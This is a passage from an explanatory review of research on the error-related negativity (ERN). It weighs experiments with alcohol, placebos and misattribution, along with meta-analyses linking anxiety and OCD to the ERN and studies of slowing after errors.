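| Usual reward, change direction | 3% | 28% |
| Smaller reward, change direction | 5% | 62% |

The joystick task may have been harder because patients had to remember their last movement and reverse it, whereas in the other task the numbers on the screen always determined the right key. The lesion mainly harmed their ability to change what they were doing, especially when the cue was a loss of reward. Difficulty using bad news need not involve any change in how the news felt.

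Neither team recorded the ERN during these tests or asked patients how they felt about their mistakes. Both teams also tested patients soon after the lesion, but relief from OCD usually takes weeks or months to develop. To connect distress with error monitoring, researchers would have to measure the ERN, the share of errors that patients notice and correct, and how much those errors bother them, before surgery and several months later.

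## Experiments that tried to change the feeling, 2001 to 2018

Drugs, instructions and misleading stories are less drastic than surgery and might change, for an hour or so, how much errors bother healthy volunteers. Researchers can assign the volunteers to groups at random, so these experiments can be better evidence of cause and effect than correlations between the ERN and startle blinks.

Experiments that tried to change how people feel about their errors can test two ideas. If the ERN is partly emotional, people who feel less bad about their errors should have smaller ERNs. If error monitoring needs negative affect, the same people should also miss more of their errors, correct fewer of them or adjust less well afterwards. Most of the experiments measured the ERN carefully but barely measured monitoring, so they mainly test the first idea.

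Even then, a smaller ERN supports the emotional theory only if the change in feeling caused it:

change in ERN = a × b + c

Here a is the change that the treatment makes to negative affect, b is how much the ERN changes for each unit of affect, and c is the treatment's effect on the ERN by any other route, such as making people drowsy. According to the emotional theory, b is not zero. To test this, researchers need a treatment with a large a and a small c, and such treatments have been hard to find.

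### Sedatives and small amounts of alcohol

In 2001 Johannes and colleagues reported that the anti-anxiety drug oxazepam, a benzodiazepine, alters action monitoring. Moser and colleagues cite this study as evidence that such drugs reduce the ERN. Cofresí and Bartholow (2020), in *Acute effects of alcohol on error-elicited negative affect during a cognitive control task*, cite a similar result from 2004 for lorazepam, another benzodiazepine.

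Benzodiazepines calm people but also sedate them. A drowsy person may take longer to work out which way the middle arrow points, and under both the conflict model and the comparator model, that delay would make the ERN smaller. Researchers therefore can't learn much about feelings from a smaller ERN after a sedative unless they can rule out this effect.

Ridderinkhof and colleagues gave people alcohol in 2002. According to the review *Errors and Action Monitoring*, people given low doses made no more errors than after a placebo and responded only about 8 ms more slowly, but their ERNs were smaller. After a placebo, misleading stimuli interfered less with people's responses on the trial following an error, but this adjustment disappeared after alcohol. They concluded that alcohol weakens the brain's ability to detect slips.

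Sedation is a less convincing explanation here, since performance barely changed. But the result can also be explained without emotion. In *Alcohol and error processing*, Holroyd and Yeung considered how the learning and conflict models could explain it. In the learning model, a drop in dopamine produces the ERN. Alcohol raises dopamine levels, which might mask that drop. Yeung and colleagues also proposed that alcohol impairs vision, making it harder for people to know whether they had responded correctly. They showed that blurring the stimuli reduces both the ERN and the adjustment after errors, much as alcohol does. However, the brain's electrical responses to the stimuli did not change at Ridderinkhof's low doses, so poor vision is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

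### Alcohol and reported feelings

Bartholow, Henry and colleagues (2012), in *Alcohol Effects on Performance Monitoring and Adjustment*, measured mood and, unlike Ridderinkhof and colleagues, asked people after each response whether it had been right. They randomly assigned 67 adults to one of three drinks. One group drank enough vodka and tonic to reach a breath alcohol concentration of about 0.09%, slightly above the usual American limit for driving. A placebo group believed they were drinking a moderate amount of alcohol but received only a trace. The third group knew their drink contained no alcohol.

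Participants then saw a photograph of a Black or white man's face for a fifth of a second, followed by a picture of a gun or a tool. They had half a second to identify the object by pressing a key. People tend to mistake tools for guns after seeing a Black face because of racial stereotypes. The researchers chose the task partly because such mistakes matter to people. After each response, participants pressed another key for "sure correct", "don't know" or "sure incorrect".

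| | Alcohol | Placebo | No alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reported negative affect (points) | −1.52 | +0.95 | −0.23 |
| ERN (µV) | −4.72 | −11.40 | −7.51 |
| Error positivity (µV) | 5.07 | 7.77 | 8.53 |
| Correct responses | 80% | 91% | 88% |
| Errors that people recognised | 87% | 81% | 72% |

Bartholow and colleagues found that the ERN was smallest in people who had drunk alcohol, whose negative affect had also fallen. In a statistical model, this fall accounted for a significant part of alcohol's effect on the ERN and on adjustment after errors. They concluded that alcohol reduces the ERN at least partly because it makes errors less distressing.

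However, the difference in feeling was small. The questionnaire has ten negative items rated from 1 to 5, so scores run from 10 to 50. The alcohol group averaged 12.0 before drinking and 10.5 afterwards, close to the minimum. Compared with placebo, alcohol lowered negative affect by 2.47 points and the ERN by 6.68 µV. If affect explained the whole difference in the ERN, b would be about 2.7 µV per point, and someone who scored 20 instead of 10 would have an ERN 27 µV larger. That is not believable, so either c is large or the questionnaire missed most of the relevant feeling.

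The model also compared the drinkers with the placebo group, whose ERNs were unusually large. They were 6.68 µV larger than the drinkers' ERNs and 3.89 µV larger than those of people who knew they were sober. Bartholow and colleagues had expected the placebo group to have larger ERNs than the sober group, because people who expect alcohol to impair them may become more vigilant to compensate. The ERN differed by 2.79 µV between the alcohol group and the group who knew they were sober, but the change in negative affect did not differ reliably.

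Random assignment doesn't solve the problem either, because the researchers randomly assigned only the drinks, not the feelings. To estimate b, they had to use the correlation between people's change in affect and their ERN. Alcohol may affect some people more strongly than others, making them both calmer and less alert. People who became calmer would then tend to have smaller ERNs even if calmness had no effect on the ERN.

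Lower accuracy is a weaker objection. In the learning model, an error at 80% accuracy gives δ = −0.80 and one at 91% gives δ = −0.91, which is 14% larger in magnitude. The placebo group's ERN was 2.4 times as large as the drinkers'. The effect of the drinks also remained when the researchers controlled for the number of errors.

Proudfit, Inzlicht and Mennin (2013), in *Anxiety and error monitoring*, took the alcohol result as support for an emotional ERN, on the reading that people who have been drinking care less about their mistakes. (Greg Hajcak was then publishing under the name Proudfit.) They distinguished feelings about an error, which they expected to change the ERN, from feelings that merely happen to be present. Someone with a spider phobia who does a flanker task near a spider is afraid of the spider. If each error brought up a picture of a spider, the fear would be about making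 errors.

By that distinction, the experiment measured the wrong kind of feeling. It measured the change in affect with a questionnaire about general mood, which participants completed before the task began. Moser and colleagues objected that a general fall in negative affect does not imply that people cared less about their errors, and suggested that alcohol might instead have reduced worry.

### Noticing errors after drinking

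The people who had drunk alcohol noticed their errors at least as well as the others, which casts doubt on Ridderinkhof's explanation that alcohol impairs the detection of errors. The result also counts against the idea that people need a normal ERN to know they have made a mistake. The alcohol group's error positivity was smaller too, which is surprising because other experiments consistently connect it with awareness of errors.

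The percentages measure detection imperfectly, since they include only the trials on which people said they were sure. The groups may also have made different kinds of error. A slip made after seeing the object clearly is easier to recognise than a mistake made by misreading the picture. If alcohol mostly added slips, drinkers would recognise a larger share of their errors without being any better at detecting them.

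The drinkers seemed to adjust less after errors than the placebo group did. After an error, misleading faces slowed the drinkers by 26 ms and the placebo group by 12 ms. But the group that knew it was sober did not reliably show less of this slowing after errors either. The difference may therefore reflect extra vigilance in the placebo group, rather than alcohol removing a normal adjustment.

### Pain relief and reappraisal

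If errors and pain share a process in the cingulate cortex, treatments for pain might also weaken the response to errors. Koban, Brass and colleagues (2012), in *Placebo Analgesia Affects Brain Correlates*, gave people a placebo they believed would relieve pain. The placebo increased the error positivity but not the ERN during a go/no-go task, in which people press a key for one stimulus and hold back for another. The increase came from participants whose pain tolerance had changed, so it seems to depend on whether the placebo worked.

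Randles and colleagues (2016) gave 62 people either a real painkiller, acetaminophen (paracetamol), or a placebo before a go/no-go task. The drug reduced the error positivity and, again, did not reliably change the ERN. The two treatments moved the error positivity in opposite directions, so the results don't support the simple explanation that pain relief makes errors matter less. They do fit the earlier finding that sweating after errors was related to the error positivity and not to the ERN.

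People can also try to change their feelings by reappraisal, which means thinking differently about a situation. Hobson and colleagues (2014) reported that the ERN became smaller when people used reappraisal to reduce negative emotion. This avoids the side effects of drugs, but c may still be large. Someone who decides to be less emotionally involved in a task may also try less hard and pay less attention to the stimuli, and all three computational models can explain a smaller ERN in that case. The paper's title is *Emotion down-regulation diminishes cognitive control*, and if reappraisal weakens control as well as emotion, either change could have made the ERN smaller.

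### Blaming a herbal supplement

To separate feeling from effort, researchers needed to make errors less upsetting without changing how people did the task. Michael Inzlicht and Timour Al-Khindi tried using misattribution, in which people attribute a feeling to the wrong cause. In a 1970 experiment, people with insomnia took a sugar pill at bedtime. Those who expected it to make them anxious fell asleep faster than those who expected it to relax them, presumably because they could blame the pill for their restlessness.

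Inzlicht and Al-Khindi (2012), in *ERN and the placebo*, argued that earlier evidence for an emotional ERN was correlational or failed to separate feeling from performance. They gave students a drink that supposedly contained a herbal supplement. They told one group that it could cause side effects such as anxiety and a racing heart, and the other that it had no side effects. If people in the first group felt tense after an error, they could blame the drink. Both groups then did a go/no-go task with the letters M and W, in which 85% of trials called for a key press.

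In the pilot study for *The misattribution of emotions and the error-related negativity*, anxiety after the task averaged 1.97 on a four-point scale in the misattribution group and 2.29 in the control group. In the main experiment, the ERN was 40% smaller in the misattribution group, although the two groups responded equally fast and wrongly pressed the key on about 47% of the trials where they should have held back.

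This looked like strong evidence that the ERN is partly emotional, because a could be large while c stayed close to zero. It was also fragile. The main experiment analysed 36 people, with fewer than 20 in each group, and the difference had a p-value of 0.019. Two later experiments repeated it with larger samples:

| Experiment | People | ERN, misattribution (µV) | ERN, control (µV) | Lower anxiety with misattribution? |
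|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ERN and the placebo* (2012) | 36 | −3.92 | −6.52 | Yes, in the pilot |
| Bonn (2016) | 99 | −2.76 | −3.05 | No |
| Toronto (2018) | 79 | −5.68 | −3.94 | No |

The Bonn experiment is by Cano Rodilla, Beauducel and Leue (2016), in *Error-Related Negativity and the Misattribution of State-Anxiety Following Errors*. They followed the published description and deliberately did not ask the original researchers for further details. The ERN did not differ reliably between their groups. They summarised the evidence with a Bayes factor:

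BF = P(new data | the original effect) / P(new data | no effect) = 0.10

The new data were therefore ten times as likely if misattribution had no effect as if it had the effect the original experiment suggested. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now give the original effect a probability of about 9% (0.10 / 1.10).

That calculation tests an effect as large as the original one, and a smaller effect is harder to exclude. The ERNs in Bonn were less than half as large as those in the original control group, so a 40% reduction would be only about 1.2 µV. The 95% confidence interval for the difference includes that value, since it ran from a 1.06 µV increase to a 1.63 µV reduction. When Cano Rodilla and colleagues pooled their data with the original data, the Bayes factor was 0.39, slightly short of their threshold for relevant evidence against an effect.

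In Toronto, Nathaniel Elkins-Brown, Blair Saunders and Inzlicht himself repeated the experiment as a registered report, meaning the journal accepted their plan before they collected the data. Each person did the task twice, once after taking a pill and once without its supposed effects. To make the pill believable, the researchers took a saliva sample and secretly switched it for one containing starch, which turned iodine blue and seemed to show that the supplement was working. They excluded only one participant for thinking that the pill was fake.

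The ERN was somewhat larger in the misattribution group, the opposite of the prediction, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The planned sample gave a 90% chance of detecting a fairly small effect. The researchers calculated that the 2012 experiment would have had a 14% chance of detecting an effect of that size. They acknowledged that they had made choices about exclusions and analysis in the 2012 experiment that they had not fixed in advance, and that its result may have been a false positive.

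### An experiment that did not change the feeling

The task made people in the Toronto experiment slightly more anxious, from 1.80 before it to 2.07 afterwards on the four-point scale, but the increase was about the same whether or not they could blame the pill. Without a difference in distress, there could be no resulting difference in the ERN, however strongly distress affects it. Elkins-Brown and colleagues recognised that the experiment therefore couldn't show whether a real reduction in distress would make the ERN smaller.

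The 2012 finding that this story reduces the ERN has now failed to replicate twice, including once in the original laboratory with nearly identical materials. The finding that the story reduces anxiety has also failed to replicate twice, and the pilot study behind it was small. The simplest explanation is that both findings were false positives, so *ERN and the placebo* no longer provides much support for an emotional ERN.

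Cano Rodilla and colleagues still tried to test the theory with their data by looking at the 23 people in the misattribution group whose anxiety was below average, since these people might have successfully blamed the drink. These 23 people's ERNs averaged −3.68 µV, somewhat larger than the control group's. But most of them may just have been calm people, and the control group still included everyone, anxious or not. Selecting people by how they feel brings back the problems of correlation that the experiment was meant to avoid.

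The anxiety questionnaires may also have measured the wrong thing. People rated how tense or worried they were before and after hundreds of trials. Someone could feel relaxed overall and still be annoyed for a moment after each mistake. If the pill had reduced that annoyance, the unchanged ERN would count against the emotional theory, but nobody measured the annoyance. Another possibility is that people were too calm for misattribution to make much difference. In an exploratory analysis, though, the effect was no clearer in people whose anxiety had risen more during the task without the pill.

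Even a successful replication would have left the second question open. The original experiment reported a much smaller ERN with no increase in errors, which gives little reason to think that people need a full emotional response to perform well. But the number of errors only shows how often people failed to hold back. It doesn't show whether they noticed afterwards, and a person cannot correct a key press that should not have happened at all. In the original experiment, larger ERNs went with fewer errors only in the control group, which might have meant that misattribution had disconnected the ERN from behaviour. However, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and both replications found the relationship with and without misattribution.

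### Frowning after a drink

The later experiment by Cofresí and Bartholow comes closer to measuring how people react to the error itself. They recorded activity in the frowning muscle during a flanker task, after people had drunk either alcohol (0.80 grams per kilogram of body weight), a placebo or plain tonic. Seventy-four people provided usable data. The muscle was more active after errors than after correct responses in the placebo and tonic groups, but not in the alcohol group. The ERN was also smaller after alcohol, though the evidence for this was modest.

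This is more direct evidence that alcohol weakens a negative reaction to errors, but other measurements conflict with it. Participants' reports of their feelings did not differ between the drinks. *Alcohol and the dysregulation of cognitive control*, a New Zealand thesis, measured skin conductance and heart rate after errors in people who had drunk alcohol or a placebo. Its results went against the idea that alcohol reduces the negative affect errors cause. Sweating and a slower heart can also reflect attention, so activity in the frowning muscle may be the better measure. Still, the conflict makes it harder to say how much alcohol changed people's feelings.

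Cofresí and Bartholow also compared the ERN and the frown on the same errors, which the startle experiments did not do. In the tonic group, people frowned more after errors with larger ERNs, as the emotional theory predicts. In the placebo group, they frowned less after such errors, and in the alcohol group there was no relationship. The researchers suggest that people who believe they have drunk alcohol blame the drink for their mistakes, which would again be misattribution. If so, blaming the drink did not make the ERN smaller, since the placebo and tonic groups had similar ERNs. It is also hard to see why it would reverse the relationship instead of weakening it. With only 21 to 28 people in each group, the pattern needs to be replicated.

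An earlier analysis of the same experiment had found that the alcohol group recognised their mistakes as accurately as the others. So people can know they have made an error without the frown that usually follows, though they may still feel something that the muscle doesn't show. In all three groups, misleading arrows reduced accuracy less on the trial after an error, a common adjustment that the drinks did not affect. A stronger frown also did not predict a faster or more accurate response on the next trial. However, the participants had about five seconds between trials and no reward for improving, so feelings might still influence adjustment when mistakes have consequences.

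## Anxiety and the size of the brain response, 2000 to 2026

Researchers can also look for emotion in the ERN by comparing people who differ in how anxious they generally are. If the ERN partly reflects how bad an error feels, people prone to distress should tend to have larger ERNs. Many laboratories have made these comparisons because they require only a questionnaire or a diagnosis alongside the EEG, though they reveal little about the moment of a mistake.

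People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) often repeat actions such as checking a lock, as if something were still wrong. *Performance monitoring in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, by Nieuwenhuis, Nielen and colleagues, describes a proposal that the brain in OCD generates excessive error signals, which cause the symptoms. In 2000, William Gehring, Joseph Himle and Laura Nisenson gave a Stroop task to people with OCD and to people of the same age without it. The patients had larger ERNs, and those with more severe symptoms tended to have larger ERNs than other patients.

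In *Error-related psychophysiology and negative affect*, Hajcak, McDonald and Simons (2004) studied general distress instead of a disorder. They picked 40 students who said they often felt negative emotions and 20 who said they rarely did. The students saw the words "red", "green" and "blue" in coloured type and pressed one button if the word matched its colour and another if it did not. The researchers excluded people who made fewer than 15 errors in 576 trials, which left 32 distressed students and 13 others.

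The distressed students had a larger negative voltage than the less distressed students just after both errors and correct responses, and the difference between the groups was no larger for errors. This fits poorly with the idea that distressed people react more strongly to mistakes, and Hajcak and colleagues suggested that these students monitored all their responses more intensively. The distressed students also sweated more after errors, which fits the emotional theory better, but only nine of the less distressed students had usable sweat recordings. The two groups were equally fast and made similar numbers of errors.

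### A correlation that shrank

In *On the relationship between anxiety and error monitoring*, Moser and colleagues (2013) combined 37 studies and found an average correlation of −0.25 between anxiety and the ERN. They suspected that worry mattered more than physical symptoms such as tension. The correlation was −0.35 in studies of worry, including studies of OCD and generalized anxiety disorder, and −0.09 in the other studies, which mostly used questionnaires that mixed worry with physical symptoms or low mood.

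Most of these studies were small, with a median of 40 people. In a study of that size, a sample correlation is statistically significant only if it is stronger than about 0.31. If journals are more likely to publish significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to overestimate the link, and averaging them will not remove the bias.

Saunders and Inzlicht (2020), in *Assessing and adjusting for publication bias*, tried to estimate how much publication bias had inflated the correlation between anxiety and the error-related negativity. They added newer and unpublished work, bringing the total to 58 effects from 3,819 people, and the average correlation fell to −0.19. It was −0.22 in the published studies and −0.03 in the seven unpublished ones. The unpublished studies included more healthy volunteers and broader anxiety questionnaires, which may explain some of the gap. But one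 unpublished study compared people with generalized anxiety disorder to healthy people, 273 in all, and did not find the expected link either.

Saunders and Inzlicht then applied five methods of correcting for missing studies. One of them fits a line to the results:

predicted correlation = b₀ + b₁ × SE

SE is a study's standard error, which is roughly 1/√(n − 3) for a study of n people, so it shrinks as studies get larger. The intercept, b₀, is the correlation the line predicts when SE is zero, as it would be in a study of unlimited size. The researchers estimated b₀ = −0.05, which was not significantly different from zero, and b₁ = −1.11. For a study of 20 people, the line predicts a correlation of −0.05 − 1.11 × 0.24 ≈ −0.32. For 66 people, the average in this literature, it predicts −0.19.

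This method tends to correct too much. Another, which fills in results that seem to be missing from the literature, barely changed the estimate (−0.18) and probably corrects too little. A third models the chance that a null result gets published. It gave −0.14, which Saunders and Inzlicht consider a reasonable guide for future work. The average of all five was −0.12, but it should not be given special weight because the methods disagree. Still, four of the five found a small, nonzero link.

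A correlation of −0.12 means anxiety accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in the ERN (0.12² ≈ 0.014). If two people are picked at random, the more anxious one will have the larger ERN about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link. If people's ERNs vary as much as in the recordings by Kappenman and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 5.9 µV, someone one standard deviation more anxious than average would have an ERN about 0.7 µV larger than average. This difference is smaller than the noise left in one person's recording after 25 errors. Measurement noise weakens the correlation, so the real link may be somewhat stronger, but even a true correlation of −0.2 would leave 96% of the variation unexplained.

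A study would need about 540 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.12 with the usual two-tailed test. With 66 people, the chance is about 16%. Yet 43% of the results that Saunders and Inzlicht collected were significant. Part of the excess may arise because the link really is stronger in some groups than in others, but an excess would also appear if null results often went unpublished.

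### Where the link is stronger

Saunders and Inzlicht also corrected the estimates for different kinds of study:

| Studies | People | Correlation before correction | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,819 | −0.19 | −0.12 |
| Worry | 2,792 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| Mixed anxiety | 1,027 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| People with a diagnosis | 2,117 | −0.23 | −0.15 |
| Volunteers | 1,702 | −0.15 | −0.06 |

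Correcting for publication bias almost removed the difference between worry and mixed anxiety, because the worry studies showed the clearest signs of that bias. The correction had less effect on the difference between people with a diagnosis and volunteers. However, the two comparisons overlap, because about two-thirds of the worry studies used people with a diagnosis.

The evidence is strongest for OCD. Saunders and Inzlicht describe a 2019 meta-analysis by Anja Riesel of 38 OCD studies, in which patients' ERNs were about 0.55 standard deviations larger than other people's in tasks with competing responses, such as the flanker task. With groups of equal size, this equals a correlation of about −0.27. This effect too became smaller as samples grew. A systematic review, *Electrophysiological Correlates of Cognitive Dysfunction in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder (OCD)*, reports that children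 and teenagers with OCD have repeatedly shown larger ERNs, often with no change in the response to correct answers. Hajcak and colleagues did not find this more specific pattern in distressed students.

The enlarged ERN in OCD seems mostly limited to tasks with competing responses. It does not reliably appear when patients learn by trial and error which response is right. If patients simply found mistakes more upsetting, their ERNs should be larger in both kinds of task, although an error may bother people less when they are only guessing.

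Depression is harder for the emotional theory to explain, because depressed people often judge their failures harshly and so might be expected to have large ERNs. According to Proudfit and colleagues, people with generalized anxiety disorder did not have the usual enlarged ERN if they were also depressed at the time, whereas past depression made no difference. They suggest that anhedonia, a loss of interest and pleasure, may counteract the effect of anxiety. This is plausible, since someone who has lost interest in things may not care about a flanker task. Pasion and Barbosa (2019) combined 64 studies of anxiety and depression and found an overall difference of only 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.24 for anxiety alone. Other researchers have reported an enlarged ERN in depression, so the question is not settled.

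The link between the ERN and anxiety may also depend on how the task is set up. Buzzell, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Flanker task parameters are related to the strength of association between the ERN and anxiety*, compared the task setups in the 46 flanker studies from Saunders and Inzlicht's collection. The estimated link was more than twice as strong in studies where people responded with two hands instead of two fingers of one hand, and in studies where they received feedback between blocks of trials, such as a message to go faster. Whether the task used letters or arrows made no clear difference.

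These settings might explain why some laboratories find the link and others don't. But nobody assigned the settings at random, so laboratories that had people respond with two hands may also have differed in whom they tested or how they measured anxiety. Buzzell and colleagues also started from the same published results, including any that publication bias had inflated. An experiment that gave the same people both versions of the task would be a better test.

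### Threat or compensation

Proudfit and colleagues offer an explanation for the weak link between anxiety and the ERN. They argue that anxious people are more sensitive to uncertain threats, and that an error is such a threat because it exposes a person to unknown danger. On this view, a large ERN is an early sign of that sensitivity, and worry develops later as a way of coping with it.

They support this order of events with an experiment in which clinically anxious six-year-olds, most of whom had phobias, had larger ERNs. Children of that age may not yet worry the way adults do. But Moser and colleagues reply that other experiments by the same research group found an unchanged or even smaller ERN in anxious or anxiety-prone children.

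Moser and colleagues have a different explanation, the compensatory error-monitoring hypothesis. Worry takes up working memory, the limited capacity for keeping information in mind, so anxious people find it harder to keep the task's goals active between trials. When they make an error, they compensate with a burst of extra attention to the stimulus. In the conflict model, this activates the correct response more strongly while the wrong one is still active, which makes the ERN larger. The extra effort also lets anxious people perform as well as others. In their 2013 meta-analysis, the correlation between anxiety and the number of errors was only −0.02.

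This explanation still involves emotion, because worry is unpleasant. But the unpleasantness would come from worry that was there before the mistake, and the ERN would reflect the effort to overcome that distraction. Anxiety would then change error monitoring even if errors did not feel any worse.

If worry enlarges the ERN by filling working memory, an emotionally neutral memory task should enlarge it too. Moran and Moser tested this with 29 students in *On the relationship between anxiety and error monitoring*. Before each flanker trial, the students memorised five digits, either in numerical order or scrambled. The ERN was larger when the digits were scrambled, but the brain response after correct answers did not change. The increase tended to be larger in people whose brain activity changed more while holding the scrambled digits in mind (r = −0.51).

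The result shows that the ERN can grow without any emotional content in the task, but not that worry enlarges it in the same way. Working with scrambled digits may also be more stressful, so the threat explanation could account for the result too. Moser and colleagues suggested a more direct test: make people worry and see whether their ERNs grow. Earlier experiments had made people afraid, for instance of a nearby spider, without changing the ERN. Proudfit and colleagues discount such fear because it is not about errors, while Moser and colleagues think it is the wrong kind of anxiety.

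Moser and colleagues also raise a strong objection to the threat explanation. If the ERN reflected how threatening errors are, it should be larger in people who report being especially concerned about mistakes and tend to see them as failures, but three studies found no such relationship. Their objection that the ERN does not track the startle blink, based partly on their reanalysis of the 2008 data, also counts against the threat explanation.

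Their own explanation has since lost some support. They had argued that the threat explanation could not account for the especially strong link with worry. In Saunders and Inzlicht's corrected estimates, that link is barely stronger than the link with mixed anxiety, so there may be little difference to explain.

The findings on task settings don't clearly favour either side. One version of the compensation hypothesis holds that verbal worry makes right-hand responses harder to suppress than left-hand ones. That should matter only when people use both hands, as Buzzell and colleagues found. But they also reasoned that letters might encourage verbal worry more than arrows do, and letters did not strengthen the link. A comparator could explain the two-hand effect without any role for worry, since using the wrong hand is a bigger mismatch than using the wrong finger. Feedback between blocks might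 make anxious people feel judged, as the threat explanation would suggest. Or calm people might relax their monitoring when told to hurry, while anxious people keep theirs high.

### Punishing the errors

Both sides have had to explain an experiment by Tanja Endrass and colleagues (2010). People with OCD and healthy people did a flanker task under neutral conditions and again when errors cost them money. According to the review *The extended fronto-striatal model of obsessive compulsive disorder*, the patients had a larger negative voltage than the healthy people in the neutral condition, after both errors and correct responses. Punishing errors enlarged the healthy people's ERNs but not the patients', and the groups no longer differed significantly.

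Moser and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most serious problem for the threat explanation. If people with OCD find errors especially threatening, losing money should affect them at least as much as it affects anyone else. Under the compensation hypothesis, the patients were already making as much extra effort as they could, so punishment could not increase it.

However, the same argument also works for the threat explanation. Someone who already treats every slip as a disaster may not find one any worse when it also costs a few coins. Both explanations then predict that punishment will leave the patients' ERNs unchanged, so the experiment can't show which is right. Measuring the startle blink as well would help. If punishment made patients blink more strongly after errors without enlarging their ERNs, that would show that their sense of threat could still increase, and a larger ERN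 would be hard to interpret as a stronger response to threat.

A later experiment found nearly the opposite. In *Punishment has a lasting impact on error-related brain activity*, Riesel, Weinberg and colleagues told people that errors would be punished in some blocks of a flanker task but not in others. They punished 50% of the errors in the punishment blocks during the first half of the session and none during the second. The ERN was larger in the punishment blocks and stayed larger after the punishments stopped. The increase appeared in people with high trait anxiety but not in those with low anxiety.

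The threat explanation predicts this result. Moser and colleagues object that the anxiety questionnaire was one of the mixed ones, and that the anxious people did not have larger ERNs to begin with. If so, their ERNs had not yet reached their limit. But the calm people's ERNs should also have had room to grow, and they did not grow, whereas the ERNs of healthy people grew in the experiment by Endrass and colleagues. The two experiments therefore gave conflicting results on how punishment affects people who are not anxious, and neither explanation accounts for both results without further assumptions.

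The effect of punishment lasts, so people can apparently learn to produce a larger ERN in situations where errors used to be punished. Proudfit and colleagues suggest that critical parenting might have a similar effect over a childhood. The learning model of Holroyd and Coles offers a simpler possible explanation, that the brain had learned to assign a lower value to errors in the blocks where they had been punished and had not yet unlearned it. The ERN could then stay large whether or not the person still felt threatened.

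### Treatment, diagnosis and family risk

Proudfit and colleagues also propose that a large ERN is an inherited sign of risk for anxiety disorders. They cite evidence that genes account for about half of the variation in the ERN, and that healthy relatives of people with OCD have larger ERNs too. The enlargement also seems to outlast the symptoms, since the ERN remained large after successful treatment in several studies of anxiety and OCD.

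If that is right, the ERN is a poor measure of current distress, because treatment reduced the distress but not the ERN. Moser and colleagues doubt one of these studies, in which children with OCD had therapy, because the children's scores were still around the cut-off for a diagnosis afterwards. Some evidence also links the ERN to how ill people are. In *Error-Related Brain Potentials as Biomarkers of Pathology Severity and Treatment Resistance*, a comparison of 26 people with OCD and 26 without, the ERN was larger in patients with more severe OCD, as Gehring's team had found in 2000. The patients' error positivity, a later brain response, was almost absent, so a large ERN need not come with a strong later response.

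Härpfer, Carsten and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Performance Monitoring as a Transdiagnostic Risk Marker*, compared the ERN in people with OCD, social anxiety disorder, a specific phobia or none of these, with 39 people in each group. They predicted that the ERN would be larger in OCD and social anxiety, which involve more worry, than in the other two groups. The ERN did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

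The researchers had chosen controls to resemble the general population, and five of them had other diagnoses, such as depression. When they compared the patients with a stricter group of healthy controls, only the patients with phobias had larger ERNs. This result is surprising under the compensation hypothesis, because phobias involve fear of particular things more than constant worry.

Their task had both features that Buzzell and colleagues associate with a stronger link. People responded with two hands, and after every block they saw a message to go faster. The lack of differences is still weak evidence against a small effect. A corrected correlation of −0.15 for clinical anxiety equals a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between groups of equal size. With 39 people in each group, comparing two groups would have only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference that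 size.

Härpfer and colleagues also ran analyses they had not planned in advance. ERNs were larger in people who had ever had an anxiety disorder, depression or a related condition than in people who had not, and larger in people with affected close relatives than in people without. These two results are hard to separate because 88 of the 122 people with a diagnosis also had a family history, compared with 15 of the other 34. When the researchers added data from an earlier study, for a total of 246 people, women who worried more had larger ERNs.

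In all three analyses, the negative voltage after correct responses was also larger. Hajcak and colleagues had found the same pattern in distressed students two decades earlier. It suggests that people prone to anxiety may check all their responses more closely, including correct ones. A stronger emotional reaction to mistakes would not explain this pattern.

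## Whether a stronger response to errors makes people perform better

If errors have to feel bad for people to handle them well, people who react more strongly to their errors should handle them better. Anxious people don't clearly fit this pattern, since their ERNs tend to be slightly larger but they make about as many errors as everyone else. Counting errors is a crude test, though, because error monitoring could help in several ways. After a wrong key press, a person can correct it at once, respond more slowly or more accurately on the next trial, or learn over many trials which choices to avoid.

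Of the ways people respond to an error, correcting it immediately seems to depend least on feeling. *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior*, a review by LoTemplio, Lopes and colleagues (2023), describes experiments in which people corrected their errors even when told not to, so the correction is probably automatic. In the antisaccade task, people also corrected errors they did not report. Some of the studies reviewed found that corrections were more likely when the ERN came sooner, but others did not.

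### Why slowing down may not help

Most research on what people do after an error concerns slowing. Researchers long assumed that people slow down to be careful. If so, slower responses after errors should also be more accurate, but many experiments have failed to find this.

People may instead slow down after an error because it distracts them. Errors are rare in most tasks, so they are surprising and draw attention away from the arrows. If the person is still thinking about the error when the next arrows appear, the response will be late and possibly wrong. Jan Wessel combined the two ideas in a 2018 theory, in which an error first disrupts performance and people adjust usefully only if they have enough time to recover before the next trial. This fits a 2009 finding by Dudschig and Jentzsch that people were more accurate after errors when the gap between trials was longer. So if distressed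 people slow down more after a mistake, they may just be more distracted by it.

Slowing after errors is also hard to measure. Suppose errors never slow a person down, but tiredness does. The person takes 400 ms to respond and makes 10 errors in the first 200 trials, then gets tired, takes 450 ms and makes 30 errors in the next 200. The average response after an error takes (10 × 400 + 30 × 450) / 40 ≈ 438 ms, and the average response after a correct one takes (190 × 400 + 170 × 450) / 360 ≈ 424 ms. The apparent slowing of 14 ms comes entirely from tiredness.

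To avoid this problem, many researchers compare the trials on either side of each error:

slowing = reaction time after the error − reaction time before the error

In the example, both reaction times nearly always come from the same half of the session, so the slowing is about zero. But reaction times vary a lot from trial to trial, and subtracting one from another combines their noise. Schroder and colleagues reported in 2020 that every common measure of slowing, including this one, has weak internal consistency, so different trials from the same person give different estimates. Accuracy after an error is a more direct measure of improvement, but LoTemplio and colleagues found few studies that had used it.

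Their review reached no firm conclusion on whether the ERN leads to any adjustment. Some studies linked larger ERNs to better overall accuracy or to more slowing, and others found neither. The reviewers suggest that the ERN may work as a general alarm, with other brain regions determining the response. If so, it would be hard to tie the ERN to any single behaviour. The proposal would also be hard to refute, because most results are compatible with an alarm that only sometimes changes behaviour.

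### Comparing people and comparing trials

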